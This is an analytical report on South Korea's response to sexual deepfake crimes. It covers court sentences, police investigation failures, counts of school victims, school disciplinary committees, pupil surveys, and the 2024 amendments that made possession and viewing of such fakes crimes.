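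On 30 October the same court sentenced the older Park to ten years and Kang to four. Park's sentence was longer partly because a few of the 61 victims were minors, so he also faced charges under the Youth Protection Act, whereas Kang was tried under Article 14-2. The heavier penalties that the Assembly had passed a month earlier did not apply to either man.

Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Deepfake Perpetrator Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* reported that the court treated the damage as equal to a leak of genuine intimate photographs, because an outsider would struggle to recognise the fakes as composites. This reasoning is limited because it ties the harm to the realism of the image. AP interviewed one of about 20 victims of a group of five men, two of them from the university. She described the fakes of her as very crude, but she still had to interrupt her doctoral studies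 for a year, and doctors diagnosed her with panic disorder and post-traumatic stress.

The defendants blamed exam stress, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and attention deficit disorder. The court rejected this because neither man had any record of treatment and their messages showed deliberate efforts to avoid detection. It attributed their crimes to resentment of successful women and feelings of inferiority towards them, which the anonymity of Telegram encouraged. The judges gave little weight to Park's apologies. They thought his remorse was not wholly insincere but came far too late, after he had sent the victims fakes to mock them, according to The Korea Times' *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years*. The prosecution had asked for ten years, and Cho Yun-hee, the victims' lawyer, said courts seldom grant the full term requested.

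All three men had their sentences reduced on appeal. In March 2025 the younger Park's sentence fell from five years to four and a half because he had settled with six victims and deposited money with the court. In April the Seoul High Court cut the older Park's sentence from ten years to nine and Kang's to three and a half. Asia Business Daily's *'Seoul National University Nth Room' Main Perpetrator's Sentence Reduced to 9 Years* gives a settlement with some of the victims as the reason for the older Park's reduction. Courts want to encourage offenders to compensate their victims, and the one-year reduction was modest, but it shortened his punishment for crimes against all the victims, including those who had not settled.

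### The wording, the platform and the police

People offered three explanations for why so few offenders were punished in these four years: the law was too narrow, Telegram made suspects untraceable, and the police did not try hard enough. The 2023 figures allow a rough estimate of how much the first can explain. Police reached a decision on 144 Article 14-2 cases that year and referred 71 to prosecutors. If they suspended 38.2 percent, or 55 cases, they closed about 18 for other reasons. Police suspend a case when they lack a suspect, so the law's narrow wording could have directly ended only those 18.

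That estimate is too low for the law as a whole, since no file was ever opened in many cases, such as those of men who kept their fakes to themselves. Among the cases that did reach court, Han Min-kyung found that the phrase "for the purpose of distribution" often decided whether a defendant was guilty, and that judges read it strictly. Only two of the 87 defendants were acquitted, however, which suggests that prosecutors mostly kept doubtful cases out of court. The wording did not prevent the conviction of the Seoul National University group, who had distributed their fakes to anyone they trusted. But the law did hamper that investigation, because most of the victims were adults and the undercover powers of 2021 were therefore little help. A journalist spent most of two years doing the undercover work instead.

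Difficulty in tracing suspects accounts for far more of the lost cases, about three-quarters of those that police did not refer in 2023. The main obstacle was Telegram's refusal to answer requests, but police had trouble with other platforms too. In July 2023 a pupil showed a high school teacher photographs of her on Twitter, now called X, taken in her classroom. Sexual fakes of her followed two days later. Police told her they could find the poster only by asking the company for the user's details. She and a colleague expected this to take too long, so they identified the poster themselves as a pupil at the school, who later faced charges.

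In both cases the victims made progress offline by asking who could have had the photographs. This is a promising line of inquiry because the offender is often somebody the victim knows. In the judgments Cho Hye-min studied, the victim was an acquaintance of the offender in 40.3 percent of cases and a current or former partner in another 6.9 percent. These shares are probably too high for fakes in general, since police find a classmate more easily than a stranger and only solved cases produce judgments. Still, when Telegram did not reply, police had reason to question the victim about her contacts, but the stations in the university case stopped investigating.

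The reopening of that case is the best evidence of how much police effort mattered. Between the suspensions and the arrest, headquarters gave the complaints to a specialist unit, which worked on them together and accepted outside help. The Assembly did not amend the offence in that time, and Telegram did not begin to cooperate. A police official denied that the earlier investigations had been inadequate and blamed their failure on Telegram's anonymity. A JoongAng newspaper editorial, carried on the portal Daum as *Stop digital character assassination*, called the early response sloppy.

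The official has a point, since no local station could have spent a year befriending a suspect over one complaint, and Won had started long before headquarters stepped in. Without her, the specialist unit might have failed too. But in Won's experience, police investigate actively only when victims bring them more evidence, which puts the heaviest burden on the victims least able to gather it. The teacher and the university graduates had colleagues, education and, eventually, a well-known journalist to help them, while a 14-year-old with fakes of herself on her phone had none of these.

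백 and 박 argue that victims stopped reporting fakes because they expected the police to catch nobody, while offenders grew bolder for the same reason. With some 160 to 180 reports a year in a country of more than 50 million people, police commanders could reasonably have concluded that the crime was rare and deserved low priority. The government gave them little reason to think otherwise. The post of gender equality minister had been vacant since February 2024, and that year's budget for preventing violence against women and helping victims was well below the previous one. Won told CNN that since 2020 the trade in sexual images on Telegram had repeatedly shrunk during large police operations and grown again once the authorities eased off.

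## From August 2024: deepfakes of pupils and teachers

Between January and July 2024, police received an average of 9.5 reports of deepfake sexual imagery a week. In the four days from 26 to 29 August, they received at least 88. Woo Jong-soo, the head of the National Investigation Headquarters, attributed the jump to victims coming forward (우, 2024, *Police launch internal probe into Telegram*). If he was right, the jump came from greater publicity, and many of the crimes were older than the reports.

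### University rooms and a list of schools

The first cases to gain publicity, from 19 August, were at universities. One of the best documented concerns Inha University. 백 and 박 describe a group of 15 men, including an Inha graduate, who made about 90 fakes of 17 women students between November 2022 and August 2024 and posted them on Telegram about 270 times. The men also used the women's personal details to make false registration cards. Lim (2024) reports in *South Korea will increase criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes* that in August police found a Telegram group whose 1,200 members exchanged fakes, addresses and student IDs. By October journalists had reported rooms named after about 70 universities.

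Other rooms sorted their material by school. Volunteers had compiled a list of schools where people feared there were victims, and on 25 August it spread across social media and online forums. A web page listing schools and universities drew three million views in about two days. President Yoon Suk-yeol called for a thorough investigation, and within the week the government promised heavier penalties.

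A school's name on the list was not evidence that anyone had made a fake of a pupil there. The best check from that week came from the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, which collected 2,492 responses from schools in two days. It announced 517 victims, a number newspapers put in their headlines. The Asia Business Daily's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'* reports that only 29 of them, 16 teachers and 13 pupils, had confirmed for themselves that someone had made a fake from their photographs. The other 488 had encountered threats about fakes indirectly, through people around them.

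Some of these threats were bluffs. The union found that after the list spread, people had contacted pupils and staff at the named schools, falsely told them they were victims, and demanded photographs, personal information or money. Volunteers publish such lists as warnings, but blackmailers can use them to choose targets. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) describes a later case in which four teenagers told their targets that fakes of them were already circulating. They used the lie to pressure the victims into making real sexual images, and produced 79 illegal recordings in ten months.

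The alarm still had a basis. Four of the country's 17 education offices later reported cases in which pupils had sent a victim's photographs and personal details to the operators of "acquaintance humiliation" rooms. But nobody confirmed the press estimate of tens of thousands of perpetrators. Police had apprehended 506 people by 25 October, a minimum figure because they had just begun looking for offenders.

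Pupils responded by removing their pictures. On 2 September a news agency photographed pupils in Daegu holding up their KakaoTalk contact lists, on which every friend had deleted their profile photo. The Defence Ministry also disabled photographs on the military's internal network. Deleting a photograph does not stop people who have already copied it from using it, as the women from Seoul National University had found. It also offers little protection against classmates, who can take their own pictures. In a Cheongju case in October 2026, police suspect a middle school pupil of using screenshots of video calls and pictures he had taken of girls from behind.

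Suspects were worried too. One online forum, renamed on 28 August, had about 21,000 members within days. High school pupils asked there whether they could face charges, and mothers asked what to do about accused sons. Other members told them not to worry because making or viewing fakes was not punishable. That was still correct for a private fake of an adult, but a fake of a schoolgirl could fall under the Youth Protection Act.

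### What the ministry counted

The Education Ministry asked schools to report every case since January. It published totals on 28 August and 9 September and promised to keep doing so.

| Reported through schools, 2024 | 1 January to 27 August | 28 August to 6 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 196 | 238 | 434 |
| Referred to police | 179 | 171 | 350 |
| Passed on for help with deletion | 97 | 87 | 184 |
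| Victims | 196 | 421 | 617 |
| Of these, pupils | 186 | 402 | 588 |
| Of these, teachers | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| Of these, other staff | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 434 reports, 243 came from high schools, 179 from middle schools and 12 from elementary schools. Schools reported more cases in ten days than in the previous eight months. A ministry official attributed the increase to prompt guidance to schools and to victims' realizing that they had to report to get help with deletion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Reports 617 Victims of 'School Deepfake'*.

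Newspapers wrote that the number of victims had tripled in two weeks. This overstates the change, because the number of reports only slightly more than doubled. Up to 27 August the ministry counted as many victims as reports, and afterwards almost two victims per report. It is unlikely that every report in eight months involved only one victim, so schools may have counted victims more carefully the second time.

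Schools did not refer 84 of the reports to the police. School staff have a legal duty to report sex crimes against minors, so victims had probably already taken some of these cases to the police themselves. The ministry's deletion figures exclude victims who asked for deletion without going through a school or education office, such as pupils who went straight to the support centre because they did not want their teachers to know. These pupils may be missing from the ministry's other figures too.

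By the end of September the total had reached 833 victims, of whom 799 were pupils, 31 teachers and three other staff. 백 and 박 still used the 6 September figures in the study they published in December 2025. They complain that public attention faded during the political crisis in which the president declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. Police figures for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable with these totals, because they count offences against victims of every age. The support centre's figures are the closest substitute. In 2024 it helped 839 victims of fakes who were under 20, almost three times the 288 minors who had asked it for help by 25 August, although the larger figure includes 18- and 19-year-olds.

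### What a school can do

A school that learns of a deepfake must treat it as school violence as well as a possible crime. Unless the victim objects, the principal must promptly separate the victim from the pupil who made the deepfake until the case is decided. Principals can settle minor cases themselves if the victim agrees. Otherwise the case goes to a school violence committee at the district education office.

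The committee can impose nine measures. From lightest to most severe, they are a written apology, a ban on contact and retaliation, service at school, community service, special education or counselling, suspension, a change of class, a transfer to another school, and expulsion. The committee can't expel middle school pupils, because middle school is compulsory. The three lightest measures can stay off the pupil's school record, which universities consult when selecting applicants.

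In a 2026 case in South Chungcheong Province, police accused a high school pupil of using photographs of three female classmates in May to make and distribute fakes. They analysed the pupil's phone, booked the pupil without detention and had referred the case to prosecutors by 22 July. Meanwhile, the committee had ordered a transfer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026).

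The classmates stopped sharing a school with the suspect about two months after the alleged offence, before a prosecutor had decided whether to bring charges. The committee does not need proof of a crime, and its order is not a criminal punishment, so the pupil could still face a trial or a protective disposition. The reported charge was under the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act, not the Youth Protection Act, although the victims were high school pupils.

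A transfer is the second-heaviest measure, and committees had seldom imposed anything that severe. Lee and Choi (2024), in *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn*, report figures that the legislator Moon Jeong-bog obtained from all 17 education offices. Committees handled 629 deepfake cases between 2022 and August 2024. In 347 of them, or 55 percent, the offender received a measure that did not go on the school record. In 99, or 15.7 percent, the offender had to change class, transfer or leave, and only two were expelled.

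The day before these figures appeared, the ministry had said that committees punished deepfakes severely because the acts were deliberate and harmful. The two expulsions are weak evidence against that claim, since committees can't expel middle school pupils, but the 15.7 percent figure is stronger evidence. Location also seems to have mattered, as committees ordered a change of class or a heavier penalty in 9 percent of cases in Seoul and 12 percent in Gyeonggi, but in about 19 percent in the rest of the country.

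The lawyer Jeon Su-min told Lee and Choi that committees treat a fake as violence without face-to-face contact, and see no need for a change of class if the offender and the victim are already in different classes. Separation can protect a victim from a beating but does little against a fake, because the offender never had to be near the victim and pupils in every class may have seen it.

Committees may have become stricter since then, but the evidence is weak. In December 2026 The Korea Daily's *Deepfake Crime* (2026) reported that a high school in South Gyeongsang Province had expelled a pupil over fakes of a teacher and two classmates. Newspapers mostly hear of pupils whom police have already referred to prosecutors, so the cases they describe are probably among the worst. By contrast, *때려도 사과하면 끝?* (2026), an October 2026 report in the business daily 이데일리, found that eight in ten measures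 for new types of school violence, not only deepfakes, over the previous three years were among the three lightest.

The school record has also given both families a reason to fight. *학폭 한 줄에 대학 갈린다* (2026), an article in the technology newspaper 전자신문, describes victims who ask for a committee hearing to get a measure on the record, and accused pupils' families who hire lawyers and appeal. According to 허's *5만6000여건 학교 신체·사이버·성폭력, '교육'은 사라지고 '법적분쟁'만 증가했다* (2026), committee hearings of all kinds rose by 88 percent in five years, while the number of cases that principals settled themselves fell by more than half.

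Committees under this pressure often lack the evidence they need. State auditors found that committees in some of Seoul's most sought-after school districts had kept no counselling records in more than 90 percent of the cases the auditors sampled, and that in some cases the missing records led to a finding of no violence (서울신문, *학폭 기록 사라지고*, 2026). In a deepfake case the best evidence is usually on the suspect's phone, which police can search and a committee can't. In South Chungcheong the police had the phone. If police have not identified a suspect, the school doesn't know whom to separate from the victim.

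Delay can also endanger the suspect. In the Cheongju case, one of the girls discovered the fakes on Friday 16 October 2026. The following Monday, two friends of one of the victims allegedly beat the boy on a hiking trail behind the school, and he went to hospital, as Lim (2026) reported in *Middle schooler beaten by fellow students over deepfake images of classmates*. Police opened inquiries into all three pupils.

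### Teachers as victims

School violence committees protect pupils, so a teacher whose pupil makes a deepfake of her has to turn to a committee for the protection of teachers' rights, which can also discipline the pupil. The teachers' rights committees received no reports of deepfakes in 2022, eight in 2023 and 20 in roughly the first eight months of 2024. The number of teachers affected rose from 12 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, and the number of pupils responsible rose from 10 to 36.

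The teachers' union described a case in which this protection failed. Someone put a teacher's face on a nude image and posted it with her personal details, and strangers began to harass her with calls and messages. She filed a criminal complaint and learned that the suspect was a pupil. She then tried to have the committee convened, but it could not meet without knowing who the suspect was, and investigators refused on privacy grounds to give the suspect's details to her, her school or the education office.

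Investigators have good reason to protect the identity of a minor who has not been found guilty. But the rule can leave a teacher with the suspect in her own class during the inquiry, because the school can't separate them if nobody there knows who the suspect is. Police could tell only the education office, under a duty of confidence, so that it could separate them without giving the teacher the name.

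Teachers were also more alarmed than the official numbers suggest. They made up 204 of the 517 victims the union counted, but only 27 of the ministry's 617. Most of the 204 had received indirect threats, and probably not all of those threats involved an actual fake. But the union had found 16 teachers with confirmed fakes in two days, while the ministry had counted ten in eight months. Teachers therefore seem to have been reluctant to report through their schools, or to have seen little point in it.

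The offender can also be someone outside the school's control. The pupil in South Gyeongsang was in high school when, according to police, he made fakes of a woman who had taught him in middle school. She found them online in 2026 and reported them to the police. In Busan, a man in his thirties who maintained computers for 19 schools copied some 220,000 photographs and videos from staff computers, including pictures of 194 female employees, according to 서울신문's *PC 점검한다더니”…女교직원 194명 사진 빼돌려 딥페이크 영상 만든 30대男* (2026). He made 20 fakes, so many of the 194 may not appear in any, though they will have had trouble being sure. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for these and other offences.

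In some cases courts have been severe with teenagers too. In September 2026 a court in Incheon imprisoned a teenager who had posted fakes of five of his teachers while in middle school, and had made fakes of six other people, including schoolgirls (서울신문's *딥페이크로 교사 성착취물 제작한 10대 법정 구속* (2026)). Education offices have mostly offered teachers help after an incident. Gyeonggi's office, for instance, opened a hotline in September 2024 and promised to cover counselling, medical treatment and medicine.

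### What teenagers told the ministry

Between 5 and 27 November 2024, the Korea Institute of Criminology and Justice questioned 2,145 pupils online for the ministry. They were in the first two years of middle school (1,052) or high school (1,093). The ministry published the results on 11 December. 백 and 박 reproduce most of the results.

Among the pupils, 97.2 percent knew about the deepfake cases in schools, and 75 percent felt anxious about them (85.9 percent of girls and 63.1 percent of boys). As reasons for anxiety, 76 percent chose that they could become a victim without knowing it, and 45.4 percent chose that the offender might be someone they knew.

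Of the pupils surveyed, 4.7 percent had seen a sexual deepfake, and 2.8 percent said that someone had used their image in one. That 2.8 percent was only about 60 pupils, some of whom may have believed a threat that was a bluff, and an online sample may not be representative. But Korea has roughly 1.8 million pupils in those four school years, so 2.8 percent would mean about 50,000 victims. The ministry had counted 799 pupils by the end of September. Even if the survey overstated the rate tenfold, most victims would be missing from the ministry's count.

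Asked what worried them most about becoming a victim, 72.2 percent of respondents chose the continued spread of the images and 59.8 percent chose people believing they were real. Another 31.1 percent feared that their parents or teachers would find out, which helps to explain why a count that relies on schools is so low. More respondents wanted help with deletion (85 percent) than a fast investigation (74.2 percent).

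The most useful answers for prevention concern motive. The researchers asked pupils why they thought such cases happened, and allowed several answers.

| Why pupils thought others made sexual deepfakes | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| As a prank | 54.8% |
| Sexual curiosity | 49.3% |
| They expect not to be caught | 44.1% |
| The punishment is weak even if they are caught | 38.2% |
| They do not think it is seriously wrong | 31.4% |
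| To harass the victim | 23.7% |
| To make money | 20.4% |
| To fit in with friends and win their approval | 12.9% |

These are guesses, since few of the pupils can have known an offender's reasons. Their own views were clearer, with 89.4 percent saying that making such images is a crime that deserves punishment and 92 percent blaming the person who made the fake. But 13.6 percent also held people responsible for failing to look after their own photographs.

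### Do young offenders know it is wrong?

Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team at the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency, told a forum in August 2026 that the most alarming thing was how many young people "lack a sense of wrongdoing". He said many suspects had treated fakes as entertainment to share with friends and told officers they had not realised it was a serious offence. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, reports that speakers at the forum called for lessons on digital citizenship and the harm that fakes do. 이데일리's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting in Seoul that November similarly argued that offenders will reoffend unless someone corrects beliefs such as the idea that a fake image harms nobody.

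백 and 박 think that this misreads the problem. They say existing lessons cover the types of digital sex crime, with examples, and how to avoid becoming a victim or an offender. Nine in ten pupils already say that it is a crime, so 백 and 박 argue that repeating this will not achieve much. They want teachers to address pupils as bystanders who will hear about a fake or receive one and then have to decide what to do.

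Their evidence that teenagers offend despite knowing better is weaker than it looks. They cite a 2023 survey as finding that 40.8 percent of young people had experience of digital sex crime as victims, offenders or both. As they correctly say elsewhere in the study, that figure covers cyberviolence of every kind, including insults, defamation and exclusion from groups, so it does not show how many pupils commit sex crimes. The 89.4 percent was measured among pupils in general, after three months of heavy news coverage. The offenders could be concentrated among the other tenth, or could have made their fakes before the coverage began.

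The police evidence has the opposite weakness, because a 15-year-old under questioning has good reason to say that he did not know how serious it was. The pupils who asked on the forum in 2024 whether they could face charges evidently suspected that they might. 백 and 박 also cite research on Telegram rooms whose members urged one another to commit offences for the thrill of doing something immoral, a thrill that requires knowing the act is wrong.

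The two positions can both be true, since a boy can know that the law forbids a fake and still regard it as a prank and expect not to be caught. The pupils' guesses about motive fit this fairly well. If so, a lesson on the law will not change much by itself. A lesson on what happens to the victim might do more, and so might a higher chance of getting caught. Asked how to prevent these crimes, 85.5 percent of the pupils chose education and 79.8 percent chose fast and certain punishment.

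The bystander approach is clearly useful whatever offenders believe, because a lesson could directly address the ways a school can make things worse for a victim. According to 백 and 박, pupils can spread rumours, pass the images around, or defend the offender and blame the victim. Staff can play down the case, fail to separate the two pupils, or look at the images unnecessarily to check the complaint.

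백 and 박 would also teach pupils who come across a sexual image of an acquaintance to ask a specialist centre for advice, or to report the image to the police or KCSC themselves, rather than tell her. Many people think they should tell her, but victims describe repeated messages asking "is this you?" as among the hardest things to bear.

Bystanders seem less likely to prevent many fakes. Only about 100 pupils in the ministry's survey had seen one. Of these, 10.9 percent had seen it on a friend's phone and 8.9 percent in a group chat with friends, where a friend's disapproval might matter. More than half had found it on an online community site, where a pupil can only report it. Offenders who post in chat rooms full of strangers have also chosen an audience that approves.

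Neither side has shown that its lessons change behaviour. 백 and 박 support their proposal with survey answers and victims' accounts, but do not compare pupils who had such lessons with pupils who did not. The ministry held a special week of prevention lessons in the autumn of 2024, and in late 2025 it was preparing new material with police. Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects fell from 81 percent in 2024 to about 62 percent in the year to October 2025, but by then police were pursuing a wider range of offences and people, so the fall is weak evidence of the lessons' effect. Gyeonggi, which had run its own programme for pupils, teachers and parents since 2021, moved that work out of its specialist centre in 2024. 백 and 박 think teaching about digital sex crimes there has suffered as a result.

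## Autumn 2024: possession and viewing become crimes

Legislators began proposing changes to the criminal law while schools were still counting victims. On 27 August 2024, two days after the list of schools started to spread, members of the National Assembly submitted five bills to punish people who made, distributed, possessed, bought or stored fakes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Punishment for Possession of Deepfake Sexual Crime Materials*. Daum News' *Government plans to penalize production, possession of deepfake content* reported that three days later the government announced that it also wanted to punish possession, purchase and viewing. By 4 September the Assembly had 28 deepfake bills before it, 18 of which concerned the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Rush to Propose Multiple Legislations*.

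Critics doubted that such a rush would produce effective laws, according to BizHanKook's *Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content*. The complaint about haste was fair, but the main gap the bills addressed, the lack of any penalty for viewing a sexual deepfake, had existed for four years.

The Assembly passed a combined bill on 26 September by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The cabinet approved it on 10 October, and the government promulgated it on 16 October. Two companion acts went through at the same time, but only the penalties took effect on publication in the official gazette, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*.

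### The law before and after 16 October

| Act | Before | From 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake in order to distribute it | up to 5 years or 50 million won | up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Making a fake with no such purpose | no offence | up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing a fake | up to 5 years or 50 million won | up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing a fake online for profit | up to 7 years | at least 3 years |
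| Buying, possessing, storing or viewing a fake | no offence | up to 3 years or 30 million won |
| Threatening someone with a fake | no specific offence | at least 1 year |
| Using such a threat to force someone to act | no specific offence | at least 3 years |

All the penalties in the right-hand column already applied to secretly filmed images. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee had deliberately matched the seven-year maximum to the one for illegal filming, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). The amendment therefore mostly gave deepfakes the penalties they would have had if the Assembly had included them in May 2020.

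The Assembly deleted the words "for the purpose of distribution" from the definition of the crime of making sexual deepfakes. This was the shortest change but probably the most important for prosecutors, because a person who makes fakes of a colleague and shows them to nobody now commits a crime. The maximum sentence for making one private fake is now the same as for sending one to the victim's entire school, so judges have to allow for the difference when they choose the sentence.

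The three-year minimum for profit replaced a seven-year maximum, which raised the longest possible term to 30 years, the limit for fixed terms under Korea's general criminal law. Offenders can still avoid prison, since a court may suspend a sentence of exactly three years and can go below the minimum if it finds mitigating grounds. The Assembly still did not extend the profit provision to people who make fakes for sale but have not yet delivered any.

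The possession offence, in Article 14-2(4), covers fakes made against the depicted person's will and fakes made with that person's consent but later distributed against their will. Keeping an edited picture that a partner consented to and nobody has distributed is therefore not a crime. The Assembly kept the rule that raises the maximum penalty by half for habitual makers and distributors, but did not extend it to habitual viewers.

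The new offences do not apply to conduct before 16 October. Possession lasts as long as a person keeps the file, however, so anyone who already had sexual deepfakes of adults had three weeks to delete them, between the vote and the law's publication in the gazette.

### The word "knowingly"

On 25 September, the day before the vote, ruling and opposition members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee agreed to add the word "knowingly" to Article 14-2(4). They were worried that people who stored or viewed a fake without realising it was fake could face investigation or punishment. For example, some messaging apps save pictures from group chats automatically, so a member who never opens the chat may have a fake on his phone. Someone on an ordinary pornography site may click on a video with no sign that the woman's face belongs to somebody else.

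Other members thought the word "knowingly" would conflict with the existing legal system and its terminology. The neighbouring Article 14(4), which makes it a crime to possess or view secretly filmed images, does not include the word. If the Assembly had added it only to the deepfake article, a defence lawyer could have argued that prosecutors had to prove more in a deepfake case than in a hidden-camera case, and a prosecutor could have argued that people could be convicted of watching hidden-camera footage without knowing what it was.

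The word "knowingly" stayed in the bill for one day. The opposition submitted an amendment to delete it before the plenary vote, and the Assembly accepted the change, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024) correctly described the committee's version as covering people who "knowingly" possess or view fakes. Some English-language coverage missed the deletion. On the evening of the vote, Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) still reported that the safeguard had passed. The enacted text, which 백 and 박 reproduce, does not contain the word.

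Watching a fake without knowing it is one is very likely not a crime, although the Asia Business Daily concluded that people can now be punished for it. Under Article 13 of the Criminal Act, a person who is unaware of the facts that make up a crime does not commit it unless a statute makes an exception, and Article 14-2 makes none. Someone whose phone saved a picture they never saw therefore has a defence whether or not Article 14-2 includes the word "knowingly".

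Deleting "knowingly" mattered more for people who only suspected that a video was fake. Korean courts accept a weaker form of intent, in which a person realises that something may be true and goes ahead anyway. The deletion lets prosecutors rely on this form against viewers who could otherwise have argued that suspicion was not knowledge. Those who wanted the word removed had good reason, since almost any member of a Telegram room could say that nobody had told him the pictures were fakes.

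A viewer's old excuse that he thought the video was real is also weaker now, because watching secretly filmed footage carries the same maximum sentence as watching a sexual deepfake. He has a stronger defense if he thought the video showed a professional performer who had consented. That is hard to believe if he belongs to a chat room where fakes appear with the victim's name, school and telephone number, or if the woman is a famous singer, but easier to believe if she is a stranger to him and the video has no caption.

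### Blackmail, deletion and support centres

The Assembly amended two other acts on the same day. It added Article 11-2 to the Youth Protection Act. The new article sets a minimum sentence of three years in prison for threatening a child or teenager with exploitation material, and five years for using the threat to force the victim to do something. The minimums had been one year and three years, the same as for an adult victim. Attempts are also punishable. Blackmail of this kind was central to the Nth Room case, and the Assembly took more than four years to set a separate penalty for it when the victim is a minor.

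The same act already allowed police to hide their identity when investigating online offences against minors if a senior officer approved first. Since the amendment, officers can begin in an emergency and obtain approval afterwards. A chat room can close or an invitation can expire while they wait for approval. Police who find exploitation material online must now also ask KCSC without delay to have it deleted or blocked.

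The other companion act, the Sexual Violence Prevention and Victims Protection Act, governs services for victims. The Assembly made the state responsible for helping to delete images and helping victims return to daily life, and gave local governments a role in deletion for the first time. Deletion support now also covers victims' personal details, which strangers use to find and contact them. The government can request the personal information it needs to recover deletion costs from offenders.

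The support centre had operated since 2018 without a statute establishing it. The amended act established it in Article 7-4 and set rules on staff qualifications, training and confidentiality. In April 2025 the ministry relaunched the centre on this basis and turned 13 specialist counselling offices and four existing regional bodies into a national network. The statute makes it harder for a later government to close the centre, but it does not fix staff numbers. 백 and 박 report that the ministry planned to assign three people to each regional centre from 2026, and think most centres would need two or three more.

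### Undercover police in adult cases

Before the amendment, police could work undercover online only if the victims were minors. On 14 November, 272 of the 273 National Assembly members present voted to extend this power to digital sex crimes against adults, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults*. The government promulgated the amendment on 3 December, and it took effect on 4 June 2025.

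The new provisions follow those in the Youth Protection Act. A prosecutor must ask a court for permission before an officer uses a false identity, although in an emergency police can start first. The provisions limit how police may use the evidence they collect, impose a duty of secrecy on them, and provide for oversight by the National Police Commission and the Assembly. They also protect officers from liability, which an officer may need if he has to handle illegal images to stay in a chat room.

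Under the new rules a detective could try going undercover, as the journalist Won Eun-ji did in the Seoul National University case. Daum News' *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn* reported that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, had promised a heavy crackdown until March 2025. The rules came too late for that campaign, so police ran it without undercover powers in cases where every victim was an adult.

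A further amendment, promulgated on 20 December 2024 and in force from 21 June 2025, allows courts to confiscate what offenders earn from fakes and filmed images. It also lets police ask KCSC to have this material deleted or blocked, which gives adults a protection similar to the deletion rule in the Youth Protection Act.

### The plan of 6 November 2024

Several of these changes also appeared in a four-part plan on punishment, platforms, victims and prevention, which the Office for Government Policy Coordination published on 6 November.

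On punishment, the government proposed the undercover powers and closer cooperation with foreign police. It also wanted authorities to be able to freeze and confiscate proceeds before an indictment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC joint deepfake sex crime response plan of related ministries*. People who admitted taking part would receive leniency, which is sensible for closed chat rooms because the people who can identify an operator have usually broken the law themselves.

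The government proposed that platforms block suspected fakes first and ask the regulator to review them afterwards. Once the regulator asked for removal, platforms would have 24 hours to comply. Companies such as Naver and Meta could face corrective orders and fines if they failed to prevent distribution. Officials also considered treating Telegram as an intermediary that provides harmful content to minors, because it circulated open links to its channels. This would let them act without monitoring private conversations, an issue that had divided people in 2020, when the regulator promised to leave such conversations alone. Although the rooms are private, operators have to advertise some of them publicly to attract members.

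The measures for victims were faster deletion, a single point of contact for support, and research on protective technology. Officials wanted AI to look for fakes in real time and send deletion requests automatically. Work on this was still under way in 2026, when The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes* (2026) reported that two ministries and the media regulator had agreed to cooperate on a model for analysing fakes.

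To prevent offences, the government promised lessons for different age groups and a campaign for the general public. Schools and youth facilities would teach teenagers that making, sharing or watching such material is a serious crime. When the cabinet approved the penalties in October, Han had said that a major difficulty was that many offenders were teenagers who did not realise how serious the offence was. He wanted nobody to overlook a crime because the offender called it curiosity.

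It was at least the fourth national plan on digital sex crime in seven years, after those of 2017, 2019 and 2020. Kim welcomed it but thought the limits of the earlier plans reflected the state's lukewarm attitude, and she saw investigation as the weakest part of the response. She also wanted police to change the rule on telling parents, which leads some minors to drop their complaints. That change would cost almost nothing and might help a frightened 15-year-old more than a longer maximum sentence would.

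### Should watching a fake be a crime?

Nobody in the Assembly voted against punishing viewers, so most of the serious debate took place outside the final vote. The arguments for the offence concerned demand, how group rooms work, and consistency with the law on filmed images.

The argument about demand is that people make fakes because others want to see them. The court judgments that Cho Hye-min studied, as summarized by 백 and 박, give this some support. In 22.6 percent of cases, the offender had asked someone else, on social media or Telegram, to make the fake. In 35.2 percent, the offender distributed fakes in Telegram groups, and in another 28.3 percent, on websites or social media accounts. Most of these offenders wanted an audience. But the threat of prosecution may not shrink that audience much, because viewers who expect never to be caught have little reason to care about a three-year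 maximum sentence.

The argument from group rooms is stronger. In New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea*, Hawon Jung, a journalist who has written a book on South Korea's feminist movements, described sharing these images as "a group sport" in which men seek approval from one another. On this view, a silent member is part of the abuse because the offender is performing for him. The law also helps investigators. Before October 2024, a detective who identified 50 members of a room trading fakes of adults could charge only those who had made or shared them. Now any member who watched is a suspect, and the promise of leniency gives him a reason to hand over his phone and name the operator.

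The Assembly acted on the argument that the law should be consistent. Watching a convincing fake does much the same thing to a woman as watching a hidden-camera video of her, and she may be unable to prove to viewers which it is. A real video exposes something private, while a fake exposes nothing true about her, but her colleagues may believe it anyway, and even those who don't will have seen her degraded. Consistency is a good reason to treat the two alike, but it isn't a reason to punish viewers of either, so anyone who thinks the 2020 offence went too far will think the same about this one.

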